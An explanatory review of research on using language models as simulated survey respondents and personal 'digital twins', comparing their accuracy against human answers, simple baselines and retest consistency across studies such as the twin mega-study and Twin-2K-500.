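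Researchers can check whether simulated answers are realistic before anyone runs an experiment, but realistic answers don't guarantee accurate estimates of a treatment's effects. Li and Ji (2026) tested this in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, using data from 59,508 people in 62 countries, some of whom had received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change. Three small models predicted people's answers almost as well as simple regressions fitted to human data, with typical errors of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 to 24 for the regressions. But the models' errors on the treatment effects were about 9 points, compared with 4 for the regressions. Adding examples from similar respondents to the prompt made the simulated answers more realistic but made the effect estimates worse in eight of nine cases.

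This can happen because an effect is a difference between two averages. If a model overestimates worry about the climate by ten points both with and without the message, the errors cancel and it gets the effect exactly right. If it is off by three points only for people who read the message, its estimate of the effect is also off by three points. The models Li and Ji used are old by now, and newer ones may make smaller errors, but those errors will still cancel fully only when they are the same in both groups.

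### Too little variation

People who share a persona still disagree with one another. The variance of a group's answers, which is the square of their standard deviation, is therefore the sum of two parts:

variance of all answers = variance between the averages for each persona + average variance among people with the same persona

Suppose age, sex, education and party account for 10% of the variance, and the model gives each persona the average answer of people like that. Every group average is then correct, but the other 90% of the variance, which comes from differences within those groups, is lost. The standard deviation of the simulated answers is √0.10, or 32%, of the human one. Real simulated answers can vary even less. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated and human answers to 27 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion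 survey. The simulated answers had 23% to 24% of the human standard deviation on average, and varied less than the human answers on every question.

Assistants are bad at the obvious remedy, which is to answer at random with the right odds. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model correctly described a 70–30 split, but when asked repeatedly for a single answer, it did not give the two answers in those proportions. Asking directly for the percentages cut the gap to human survey results by more than half. So a researcher who only wants to know how opinion divides may do better by asking for percentages than by simulating people.

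*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers an unusually clean test, because the human data had never been published and were unlikely to be in the models' training data. In 2010, 52 Koreans in their twenties imagined shopping for a week's groceries under 12 promotions, such as a coupon for one of three brands of instant noodles. They said whether they would buy noodles, which brand, and how many packs.

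The models did well on brands. The best model's choices had a 0.957 correlation with the human pattern across promotions, though the prompt included each person's stated brand preferences. The models did badly on the number of packs, and four of them chose to buy noodles every time. As a baseline, the researchers pooled all the human answers and used that one distribution for every promotion. On average, it was 0.64 packs away from the real distribution for each promotion, while the best of ten models was 1.47 packs away. The model closest to the human averages missed them by 0.73 packs, but it was 1.81 packs away from the distributions.

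The yardstick had an advantage because it used the human answers and the promotions hardly changed what people bought. Even so, a researcher who looked only at averages would have picked the wrong model. Asking models to reason before answering also made the match worse. Moon and colleagues suspect that a written justification commits the model to one answer.

More detailed personas bring simulated survey answers closer to those of real groups. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron et al., 2026) simulated people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain, using either seven demographic facts or about 175 of each person's survey answers. One question asked how likely people were to be working full-time after 63. Real answers formed two clusters, one low and one high. The demographic personas' answers bunched in the middle, while the fuller personas' answers roughly reproduced both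 clusters. Averaged over 15 questions, 42% of the demographic personas' answers would have had to change to match the human distribution, compared with 28% for the fuller personas.

The model was also better at arithmetic than the people it was imitating. Asked what €2,000 would grow to in two years at 10% interest, the demographic personas almost always gave the right answer, €2,420. Many real respondents got it wrong or said they didn't know. The fuller personas made a few more mistakes, but still far fewer than the real respondents. Garzón and colleagues used a fairly small model that ran on their own machines because the survey's privacy rules didn't allow the large commercial ones. A more capable model might well make even fewer mistakes.

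### Opinions that fit together too well

Most tests compare answers one question at a time, so they miss how answers to different questions relate, as *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) points out. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) ran the largest check of these relations in *Plausible but Not Valid*. They gave 37 models profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees, with 11 facts each, and had the models fill in a 68-question survey about work. Their score, from 0 to 1, combined answer frequencies, correlations between questions and several other properties of the data.

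The best language model scored 0.81, and the employees' real answers scored 0.89 when compared with the full sample of 263. The model did no better than a Gaussian copula, which scored 0.82. This standard statistical method records how often people give each answer and which answers go together, then generates made-up respondents with the same patterns. It had learned from the other 163 employees' answers, which the language models lacked, but it had no data on the 100 people it was simulating.

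The simulated employees were also too consistent. In the real data, a positive attitude toward change was associated with engagement at work, which was associated with better performance. The strength of this chain was 0.16 in the real data, but between 0.69 and 1.19 in the data simulated by five models. The simulated data also showed a statistically significant effect for four of seven other chains that the human data did not support. A company that relied on such data could spend money on something that doesn't improve performance.

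Newer models have not fixed this. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), a follow-up with corrected scoring and 47 models, found that the newest release scored clearly worse than an earlier one in five of ten product lines and clearly better in none. It also found that a second sample of 100 real people scored below the best models, so the score is too rough to show whether a model is better or worse than a fresh sample of that size.

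In politics, the excess consistency looks like partisanship. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gave three models demographic personas of Americans. Answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in real people, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three, did worst on every measure, and the spread of its answers within a party was only 41% of the spread among real people. However, it answered all of a persona's questions in a single response, which may have made its answers more consistent.

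Researchers usually try to reduce false correlations in simulated surveys by adding randomness, telling the model to avoid stereotypes or writing a life story for each persona. On one of the open models, these remedies weakened the correlations mostly by making each persona less stable. When real people answered the same questions ten days apart, they switched sides 8.1% of the time. The simulated people switched 15% to 18% of the time, so a simulated panel would show changes of opinion that never happened.

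Bang and colleagues instead gave each persona lasting traits: a level of interest in politics, a set of priorities among six values, and issues on which it was more liberal or conservative than its party. Personas with less interest in politics had more of these exceptions. The researchers then adjusted the answers to match published poll totals. On the same open model, correlations between unrelated issues fell to 1.1 times the human level, and personas switched sides 7.4% of the time. On GPT-6.1-Sol, the method did better than the alternative when the researchers used overall poll totals, but worse when they used totals for each party. Simulated reactions to news stories remained several times too strong with every method.

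### Training on people's choices

Another approach is to fine-tune the model on human answers. Binz and other researchers did this on a large scale in *Centaur* (2024). They assembled Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out trial by trial, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. They then trained a low-rank adapter for Llama 3.1 70B on it. According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), Centaur predicted human choices better than both the unaltered Llama and existing cognitive models, which psychologists build by hand.

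Fine-tuning helps with ordinary survey experiments too. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 studies. The training brought the models' predictions for studies they had never seen 36% closer to the distribution of human answers.

Centaur's makers consider it a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions this, because a model can match people's behavior without working as their minds do. For imitation, it matters more that Centaur has a single adapter for all 60,092 participants. It learned what people tend to do in experiments, which is useful background for imitating someone, but it doesn't model any individual participant.

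### Why a realistic group need not contain one real person

A simulation could match all of a survey's group figures without imitating anyone correctly. If someone shuffled the names on completed questionnaires among people of the same age, sex, education and party, most of the questionnaires would have the wrong name on them. But every average, spread and correlation between answers would stay the same, as would every difference between those groups, so no test that uses only these figures could detect the swap.

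In a real example, Bang and colleagues added quirks to personas at random, without looking at the respondent's answers, so a voter who strongly favors gun control may get a persona that opposes it. The quirks made the simulated public more realistic as a whole but gave no persona any new information about the person it represents. The researchers state that they do not match individual respondents.

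*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured how well personas predict both individual answers and the distribution of answers across a group. For each of two tests, the researchers built personas of 500 members of a Dutch survey panel from what they had said before 2023, then predicted their later answers. In one test, GPT-5.4 was right 47.8% of the time with no information about the person, and 53.1% of the time with a full profile and the most relevant earlier answers. The simulated group also became much more realistic with this information, as the distance between the simulated and human distributions fell from 0.530 to 0.306, where 0 means identical.

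Jia and colleagues also sorted the real respondents, and separately the simulated ones, into clusters with similar answers. In nearly every setup, the two sets of clusters matched barely better than chance. Market researchers who use silicon samples to find types of customer would probably have found types that don't exist among real customers.

Personas with few details may not contain enough information for a better model to predict answers much more accurately. In a follow-up, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used a regression on the 11 profile facts to predict each employee's answers. It did only 1.0% better than a prediction based on how often other employees gave each answer, though it had just 163 people to learn from. The Dutch personas contained far more information, and they worked best on questions that most people answer alike and for people with common patterns of answers. They did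 worst with unusual people, and advisers are usually chosen for imitation because they are unusual.

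## How closely do digital twins match their own people?

Researchers build a digital twin from one person's recorded answers or interview, then test it against that person's later answers. Comparing each twin with its own person would immediately reveal whether the twins had been matched to the wrong people. Most of the evidence on twins comes from three studies of two groups of Americans, about 3,100 people in all.

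People make awkward targets because they don't always agree with themselves. Someone who reports a great deal of confidence in the courts today may report only some in two weeks, though nothing has happened in between. Researchers therefore often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's test–retest consistency, which measures how closely people reproduce their own answers when asked again:

normalised score = twin's accuracy ÷ person's test–retest consistency

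If a woman gives the same answer to 80 of 100 questions when asked again, and her twin matches 68 of her original answers, the twin scores 68/80, or 0.85. A perfect twin could score above 1. For example, if she answers yes to a question 80% of the time and no the other 20%, two of her own answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a twin that always answers yes will match her 80% of the time. On questions like this, the twin would score 80/68, or about 1.18.

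### Two hours of interview

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each for about two hours, following a script other researchers had written for a study of American life. It asked for their life story, then about subjects such as race and experiences of arrest, and improvised about 80 follow-up questions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

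The original version of the study used GPT-4o and became known for a normalised score of 85% on the GSS. A 2026 revision repeats the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers built the main twins without training, by putting each person's interview, survey answers or both into the prompt and leaving out the person's answer to the question being asked. They also dropped 27 GSS questions that resembled interview questions. On the remaining 150, a twin's answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the person's.

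| Source of the answer | GSS accuracy |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Twin given a paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Twin given demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Twin given survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best twin's normalised score is 0.92, compared with 0.75 for predicting the most common answer for everyone. The interview and survey answers together close about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency. The self-written paragraph adds nothing, which suggests that a short biography is a poor basis for a twin.

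Much of the interview is unnecessary. When Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each transcript at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bulleted summary gave 68.7%, so the twin gets most of its information from what people report about themselves rather than from how they talk. The researchers estimate that the interview contains the answer to about one scored question in ten and gives some basis for inferring the answer to about four more. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. For the other half, the twin has to rely on what similar people tend to think.

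The twins can estimate reasonably well how likely their answers are to be right. For 200 participants, the researchers asked the twins for the probability of each possible answer instead of a single choice, and these probabilities matched how often the answers were right. Someone who consults a twin would benefit from asking for these probabilities, since a single answer doesn't show whether the interview supports it. Twins are also more consistent than people. When asked the same GSS questions twice, an interview twin repeated 96% of its answers, compared with 80% for the participants.

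Personality was fairly easy to predict. On a scale from 1 to 5, twins given only demographic facts predicted people's trait scores with an average error of 0.65, the same error as assigning everyone the sample's average. Twins given the interview and survey answers had an average error of 0.47, and people's own scores differed from their earlier ones by an average of 0.30.

In five economic games, digital twins predicted their own people's choices about as poorly as a guess based on the average choice. In one game, a player decides how much money to send to a stranger, the researchers triple it, and the stranger returns as much or as little as they like. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error across the games was 0.27 for twins with demographic facts, 0.29 for twins with the interview and survey answers, and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. The participants themselves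 were fairly consistent, with an error of 0.21 two weeks later, so more accurate predictions seemed possible. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how those values hold up when money or reputation is at stake.

Park and two co-authors have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behavior, and another co-author holds equity in it. The research team collected the data and ran the first analyses before the company existed, but made the revisions afterwards. The team has not released the interviews, which contain private life stories. This protects the participants but makes it hard for outsiders to check the interview twins.

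### Five hundred answers

Outsiders can check results on Twin-2K-500, the dataset of 2,058 people mentioned earlier (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, *Database Report*, 2025). Participants answered 500 questions over four sessions totaling about two and a half hours. Of these questions, 279 came from personality tests, 85 measured cognitive abilities and 34 measured economic preferences. Another 48 came from experiments on biases in judgment, 40 were about prices and 14 were about demographics.

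Twins built from these answers scored 72% on questions the researchers had held back, or 88% when normalised by the participants' own test–retest score, which was therefore about 82%. The twins did less well in experiments, reproducing only about half of the effects seen in people. The researchers did not compare them with simpler twins built only from a person's demographics, and the held-back questions came from well-known studies that may have been in the model's training data.

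### Nineteen new studies of the same people

Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) tried to fill both gaps in *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, published in Science Advances. Four of them had worked on Twin-2K-500, so they were partly checking their own work. They invited the participants back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy, luxury goods, political donations and fake news. Some of the studies used previously unpublished material. In total, 1,784 people took part, and the researchers had committed in advance to measuring 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share a particular article. Each person's twin was GPT-4.1, prompted with about 128,000 characters containing all of that person's earlier answers. The twins completed the same questionnaires as the participants.

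They measured accuracy by how far apart the two answers were:

accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute difference ÷ range of the scale)

On a scale from 1 to 7, the range is 6. If the person answers 5 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. This measure is forgiving, because even a random guess on a continuous scale scores between 0.5 and 0.75 on average. Such a guess misses by between a quarter and a half of the range, depending on the true answer.

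For each outcome, the researchers also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers across all participants. This correlation is high when people who give higher answers than others tend to have twins that give higher answers than other twins.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4.1 with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
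| GPT-4.1 with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| GPT-4.1 with all the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Most of the improvement over random choice comes from GPT-4.1's general knowledge of how people answer. Fourteen demographic facts add 0.012 to accuracy. The person's nearly 500 other answers add 0.002, which is too little to distinguish from chance. The participants themselves scored 0.817 when retested, but on questions from the original dataset, so this isn't an exact ceiling for the new ones.

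The full record improves the correlation more than the accuracy, and the correlation can rise even when accuracy stays the same. For example, two people with similar demographics might rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, missing each by one point. Full twins might answer 3 and 5, which also misses each by one point but puts the two people in the right order. The average correlation of 0.197 is still weak. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

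The study's preprint, Peng, Gui and colleagues' *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), suggests that much of the problem is that the 500 answers contain little that bears on these questions. The researchers used gradient-boosted trees, a standard statistical method, and trained a separate model for each outcome on other participants' answers to that same question. Even with 650 people to learn from and the same 500 answers about each person, the correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins did as well as trees trained on about 180 people, without having seen anybody's answer to the question. GPT-4.1 therefore performed respectably, but a much better model given the same record might not do much better.

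The twins' answers correlated more strongly with their own people's answers on cognitive skills, dealings with technology, and social matters such as conflict and personality. Correlations were lower for politics and for questions where one answer makes a person look good, since the twins tended to give that answer. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also found that models did well with personality tests. It gave models the answers of 816 people to one such test and had them fill in nine other psychological scales as those people. The simulated answers closely reproduced the relations between the scales across the group, but this doesn't show how well they matched each person.

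### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then found five patterns in the twins' errors. They had not planned this part of the analysis, so it is more exploratory than the correlations. But Park and colleagues later tested for the same five patterns in their own twins, which makes it possible to see which ones richer data and a newer model reduce.

*Insufficient individuation* means that twins stay too close to the base model's usual answer. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On scales converted to run from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed by an average of 0.175 from the answer GPT-4.1 gave with no persona, and by 0.252 from its own person's answer. In the other study, all 1,052 twins based only on demographic facts gave the same answer about how happy they were.

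Twins were considerably less likely to give the model's default answer when they had their person's interview and survey answers. In Park and colleagues' study, demographic twins matched Opus 5.5's answer without a persona 75% of the time and their own person's answer 61% of the time. Twins with both the interview and survey answers matched the model's answer 64% of the time and their own person's answer 73% of the time.

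*Stereotyping* means answering as a typical member of someone's demographic group. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people* gives the example of a twin that answers as an average woman instead of an individual one. The full twins in the mega-study were only 0.132 away from the demographic twins, much closer than they were to the people. Park and colleagues' best twins did better in this respect too. They agreed with their person 73% of the time and with a purely demographic prediction 69%. But twins built from a paragraph people had written about themselves agreed with the demographic prediction 75% of the time and with the person only 60%. Perhaps people writing such paragraphs mainly mention things that make them easy to stereotype.

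*Representation bias* means that twins are more accurate for some groups than for others. Peng and colleagues found higher accuracy for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. In Park and colleagues' study, the gap between the best- and worst-predicted education groups was 6.9 percentage points for demographic twins and 2.7 points for twins that also used interview and survey answers. The gap between political ideology groups fell from 7.9 to 5.2 points. People without a high school diploma and people in households with incomes under $10,000 were the hardest to predict, but they also changed their answers most between the two sessions. Some of the gap may therefore reflect unstable answers rather than bias in the model.

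The two studies disagree about political moderates, whose interview twins were the least accurate of any ideological group. This may be because the studies measure accuracy differently. Peng and colleagues' formula gives higher scores to twins whose answers are close to the person's, so a twin that tends to give middling answers would score well for a person who does the same. Park and colleagues count only exact matches, and strong partisans may be easier to match exactly because their politics predict so many of their answers.

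In the revision, interviews didn't narrow the accuracy gap between racial groups, which was 1.8 points for demographic twins and 3.6 points for interview twins. That was about the same as the gap in people's own consistency, so it isn't strong evidence of unfairness. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, which covers the original study, quotes Park as saying that interviews make models less likely to resort to "race-based generalizations".

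*Ideological biases* are consistent leanings in the twins' opinions. The twins in the mega-study were more likely than their people to think others are fair and trustworthy, and more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. They were also more comfortable with technology. For example, they accepted hiring by algorithm more readily and found targeted advertising less intrusive. When they judged the creativity of ideas, they gave lower ratings to ideas labeled as coming from humans. These biases don't follow simple party lines, and Park and colleagues found almost no shift toward liberal or conservative answers in their best twins. But a company that surveyed twins about a new hiring algorithm could wrongly conclude that its applicants wouldn't mind it.

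*Hyper-rationality* means that twins know more and reason better than the people they imitate. In a study about fees and surcharges, the twins tended to have perfect knowledge where the participants did not. They also did not show the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. But they did show a strong default effect, the tendency to stick with the option already selected, in a classic version of the experiment, though not in an unpublished one. They had probably learned the famous result from their training data, so a twin that shows a well-known bias may only be repeating published findings.

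"Hyper-rational" is a questionable description of how the twins play the economic games. In the trust game described earlier, strangers returned 47% of the tripled money on average, so each dollar sent brought back about $1.41, and sending everything was the most profitable choice. People sent 68% of their money, while twins with the interview and survey answers sent only 52%. In another game, each dollar a player contributed to a common fund returned 50 cents to that player, so the selfish choice was to contribute nothing. People contributed 74% and the twins 56%. The twins were less rational than people in the first game and more rational in the second, but they gave about half in both. Opus 5.5 with no persona also gives half in both games, and Park and colleagues think this explains the twins' behavior. If they are right, the result is mostly another example of the twins' failure to individuate.

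### Have newer models changed the result?

Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini (including Gemini 3 Pro in the preprint), Centaur, and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500. None beat plain GPT-4.1 with its randomness set to zero, which had a correlation of 0.232 and an accuracy of 0.752. Replacing the full record with a summary a tenth as long made little difference. The models date from 2025, so the mega-study does not show how well current ones would match the same people.

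Park and colleagues compare twins built on GPT-4o with twins built on the newer Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 is clearly better on the GSS, where the normalised score rose from 0.83 to 0.88 for interview twins and from 0.86 to 0.92 for twins with both the interview and survey answers. There was no progress on the economic games, where the interview twins' average error was 0.284 with GPT-4o and 0.285 with Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 was worse at matching the variation in people's answers when it had only demographic facts. Its answers varied 70% as much as people's, whereas GPT-4o's varied nearly as much as people's did.

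Fine-tuning can help when the builder already has other people's answers to the same questions. Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model than Opus 5.5, answered 69.0% of GSS questions correctly with a person's interview and survey answers in its prompt. Fine-tuning it on other participants' material and answers raised this to 75.2%, the best result in the study. With only demographic facts, the fine-tuned model reached 62.2%, so the gain depends on having rich material about each person. But this method requires asking real people the question first, so it can't be used for the new questions people most want to ask a twin.

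So newer models explain only part of the disagreement between the studies. Personal information added 12.4 percentage points to accuracy for Park and colleagues and almost nothing for Peng and colleagues. The two measures of accuracy differ, but so do the questions. For example, the GSS has 13 questions about confidence in institutions, and a twin predicting one of these answers usually has most of the others. A personality test and some arithmetic problems are much less informative about whether someone would share a news article. The economic games fit this explanation, because information about people's attitudes didn't help the twins predict their choices.

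Park and colleagues similarly warn that an interview about fashion would not be worth doing if the aim was to predict exercise habits. An adviser's twin will probably do best on problems close to those the adviser has already discussed, so a builder who wants it for another kind of problem would first have to interview the adviser about that kind.

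## Why do the same twins score both high and low?

When Toubia and colleagues tested twins built from the Twin-2K-500 answers, the twins matched people's answers 88% as well as people matched their own when asked again. In the mega-study by Peng and colleagues, the average correlation between twins and the people they imitated was only 0.197. Both results are correct, but the two teams used different measures, and a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on the other.

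Suppose Ana and Ben rate how much they like coffee, opera and camping on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Coffee | Opera | Camping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 40 | 30 |
| Ben | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Item mean | 80 | 50 | 20 |

An item mean is the average human answer to one question. Someone who predicts the item means for both people misses every answer by 10 points, which is 90% accuracy. The predictions also correlate at about 0.93 with Ana's three answers and with Ben's, because both like coffee most and camping least. But the predictions are identical for the two people, so they contain no information about how Ana differs from Ben.

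Now suppose two twins predict 81, 49 and 21 for Ana and 79, 51 and 19 for Ben. These predictions are right about whether Ana or Ben likes each thing more, but they make the differences far too small. Accuracy rises by only one point, to 91%.

### A baseline that ignores the person

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) checked whether published twins do any better than a baseline that uses no information about the person and predicts the other participants' average answer to each question. It first reconstructed Toubia and colleagues' evaluation. Participants scored 81.6 out of 100 when retested, the twins scored 72.7, and the baseline scored 75.6. The twins therefore reached 89% of the retest score, about as reported, but the baseline reached almost 93%.

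The baseline also won on three other datasets, by 1.1 to 1.9 points. One was the mega-study, and another was a set of 40 studies held out of training from SocSci210, the collection of 210 experiments that Kolluri and colleagues used for fine-tuning. The third was the set of GPT-3 answers that Argyle and colleagues produced for their silicon samples, covering four questions from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a political survey.

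The comparison is unfair to the twins in one respect, because the baseline uses other people's answers to the question being predicted and the twins don't. Jia and colleagues left such baselines out of their study of Dutch personas for that reason. If nobody has answered a question yet, it has no item mean, and a model's estimate of one may be useful. In the mega-study, the average predictions correlated at 0.77 with the real item means. So the result doesn't make the twins worthless, but it does mean that high accuracy alone is not evidence that a twin contains any information about its person.

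A correlation calculated across one person's questions can mislead in the same way, as the 0.93 did for Ana. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) found that correlations for twins of the Twin-2K-500 participants were medium to large across each person's answers, but mostly below 0.30 across people on the same question. On about half of the tasks, the correlations across people were no better than chance. In the mega-study, Ahn and colleagues found that the twins' average correlation across a person's questions was 0.35, compared with 0.42 for the item means.

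Few researchers had looked for this. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that favor using models in place of people. Only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions, and none of those reported the item mean as a baseline. One of the six was the 2024 version of Park and colleagues' interview study, but its 2026 revision includes a similar baseline, the sample's most common answer.

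### Scoring only the differences

The remedy is to subtract the item mean before scoring. What remains of each answer is the person's deviation. Ana's deviations are +10, −10 and +10, and Ben's are −10, +10 and −10. Individual fidelity is a twin's ability to predict these deviations, and Ahn and colleagues measure it with a score called de-meaned *R*²:

*d* = person's answer − item mean

*d̂* = twin's prediction − item mean

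de-meaned *R*² = (correlation between *d* and *d̂* across all pairs of person and question)²

The baseline predicts a deviation of zero for everyone, so it earns no credit. The twins that predicted 81 and 79 for coffee score a perfect 1 because predicted deviations only have to rise and fall with the real ones. This is a weakness of the measure, since the predicted deviations can be a tenth of the right size. A twin can also lose points for an error that has nothing to do with individuals, such as overestimating how much everyone likes opera. Subtracting the model's own average prediction instead of the human one raised the mega-study score from 4.4% to 5.7%.

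| Dataset | Model's accuracy | Baseline's accuracy | De-meaned *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study (GPT-4.1) | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 (GPT-4.1-mini) | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES (GPT-3) | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 (fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B) | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The accuracy formulas differ between datasets, so the accuracy figures are comparable only within a row. The last column uses only questions with ordered answers, such as ratings.

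These small scores reflect real information about individuals. When the researchers gave each mega-study participant the predictions made for someone else in the same study, de-meaned *R*² fell from 4.4% to no more than 0.04% in any of 10,000 random reassignments. Other studies also found a weak signal. Ahn and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues, who found a median within-question correlation of 0.028, and Stojanov, whose averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.29 depending on the persona.

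### How much was there to predict?

A low score could be the people's fault. If Ana rated opera at random each time, no twin could predict her deviation. Separating this noise from the stable part of a deviation requires asking people the same questions again, which Toubia and colleagues had done, typically about four weeks later. Provided that the noise on one occasion is unrelated to the noise on the other, the correlation between people's two sets of deviations is

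correlation = stable variance ÷ (stable variance + noise variance)

Over 49 questions, it came to 0.612, so 61.2% of the variance in deviations was stable, at least over a month, and the rest was noise. A twin that predicted the stable part perfectly would have a de-meaned *R*² of 61.2%, the maximum possible. The actual twins scored 5.3%, about an eleventh of that.

The stable part can be split into a general tendency and parts specific to each question. Ana's general tendency is her average deviation, +3.3, which is positive because she gives slightly higher answers than Ben overall. Subtracting it from each of her deviations leaves question-specific parts of +6.7, −13.3 and +6.7. (The example treats all of her deviations as stable.) In Twin-2K-500, general tendencies accounted for 6.4 of the 61.2 percentage points and question-specific parts for the other 54.8. Lasting differences between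 people therefore come mostly from how they respond to particular questions, and only slightly from a habit of answering high or low.

The twins did worst on the question-specific parts of people's answers, where they recovered about a tenth of the variance, compared with about a third of the variance in general tendencies. A person's own earlier answer to the same question, which the twins never saw, recovered 58% of the question-specific variance, so people's reactions to these questions were far from arbitrary. The figure fell short of 100% because the earlier answer contains noise too. It isn't a reasonable target for a twin, since twins are most useful for questions their person has never answered.

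The estimate for the mega-study is 9%, but it is less certain because participants answered each question only once. Ahn and colleagues therefore had to assume that 61.2% of the variance was stable there too. If only 30% was stable, the same twins would have recovered about a quarter of the question-specific part.

### Richer personas, other models and fine-tuning

A richer persona does help. With GPT-4.1 at zero randomness, de-meaned *R*² in the mega-study was 0.1% with no persona, 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with the full record. *R*² doubled between demographics and the full record, while the mega-study's accuracy scores barely changed, but more than nine-tenths of the variance was still unexplained. A summary of the person's psychological traits did worse than the full record at zero randomness (2.5%) but better at the default setting (3.7% against 3.1%), so it isn't clear that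 length is what matters.

Changing the model made less difference. With the full record, GPT-5 scored 2.2%, Gemini 3 Pro 2.8% and DeepSeek 3.4%, all below GPT-4.1's best result. On the Twin-2K-500 questions, the best untuned version used Gemini 2.5 Flash and scored 6.2%. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones might do better, since Park and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 made better twins than GPT-4o on attitude questions.

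When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the question-specific variance it recovered fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.7. In effect, the model produced a realistic variety of answers but assigned many of them to the wrong people. It also got worse at predicting the item means, missing them by an average of 20 points instead of 9. With a fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini that Toubia and colleagues released, the question-specific variance recovered also fell, from 5.7 points to 0.5.

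The SocSci210 models show that the benefit of fine-tuning can be limited to the studies a model was trained on. One version had a de-meaned *R*² of 7.6% on the 170 studies in its training data and 0.7% on the 40 new ones. A second version, trained to prefer real answers over alternatives, scored 3.7% and 1.8%. GPT-4o-mini, with no such training, scored 1.5% and 1.8%. It is a different base model, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison, but the fine-tuned models were no better than it at predicting individuals in new studies. Kolluri and colleagues did bring the distribution of answers in new studies closer to the human one, which is consistent with this result because a distribution doesn't depend on who gave which answer.

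Park and colleagues' successful fine-tuning fits this pattern, because their model had trained on other participants' answers to the same questions.

### Would data closer to the question help?

The twins did much better on some types of questions than on others. Ten of the 49 Twin-2K-500 questions asked whether participants supported particular policies. Ahn and colleagues found that on these, the twins recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 percentage points of stable question-specific variance, or about a quarter. On 29 questions outside the policy task, the twins recovered 0.4 of 49.7 points, or less than a hundredth. People's answers to both sets were stable enough to predict.

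An obvious explanation is that the personas include political beliefs, which are a good guide to someone's views on policy. The ANES results also suggest this, since GPT-3's score there came mostly from two questions, ideology (21.4%) and party (18.8%), while its score for patriotism was 0.05%. But data on the right subject may not be enough, because when another ten Twin-2K-500 questions asked participants to estimate how much of the public supported the same ten policies, the twins recovered only 1.5 points out of 33.9. Those questions used a 0–100 slider instead of a five-point scale, which may account for some of the difference.

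The twins could fail on the other questions because the records lack the relevant information or because the model doesn't use it. To estimate how much relevant information the records contain, Ahn and colleagues used ridge regression, a standard statistical method that keeps its coefficients small to avoid overfitting. For each question, they trained the regression on some participants' records and answers, then used it to predict other participants' answers. It scored 9.0% in the mega-study and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times the twins' scores. The regression had a large advantage because it was trained on other people's answers to the same question, while GPT-4.1 wasn't given any. Still, the records evidently contain relevant information that the twins don't use. The records may also lack much of what is needed, since even 15.4% is only a quarter of the ceiling.

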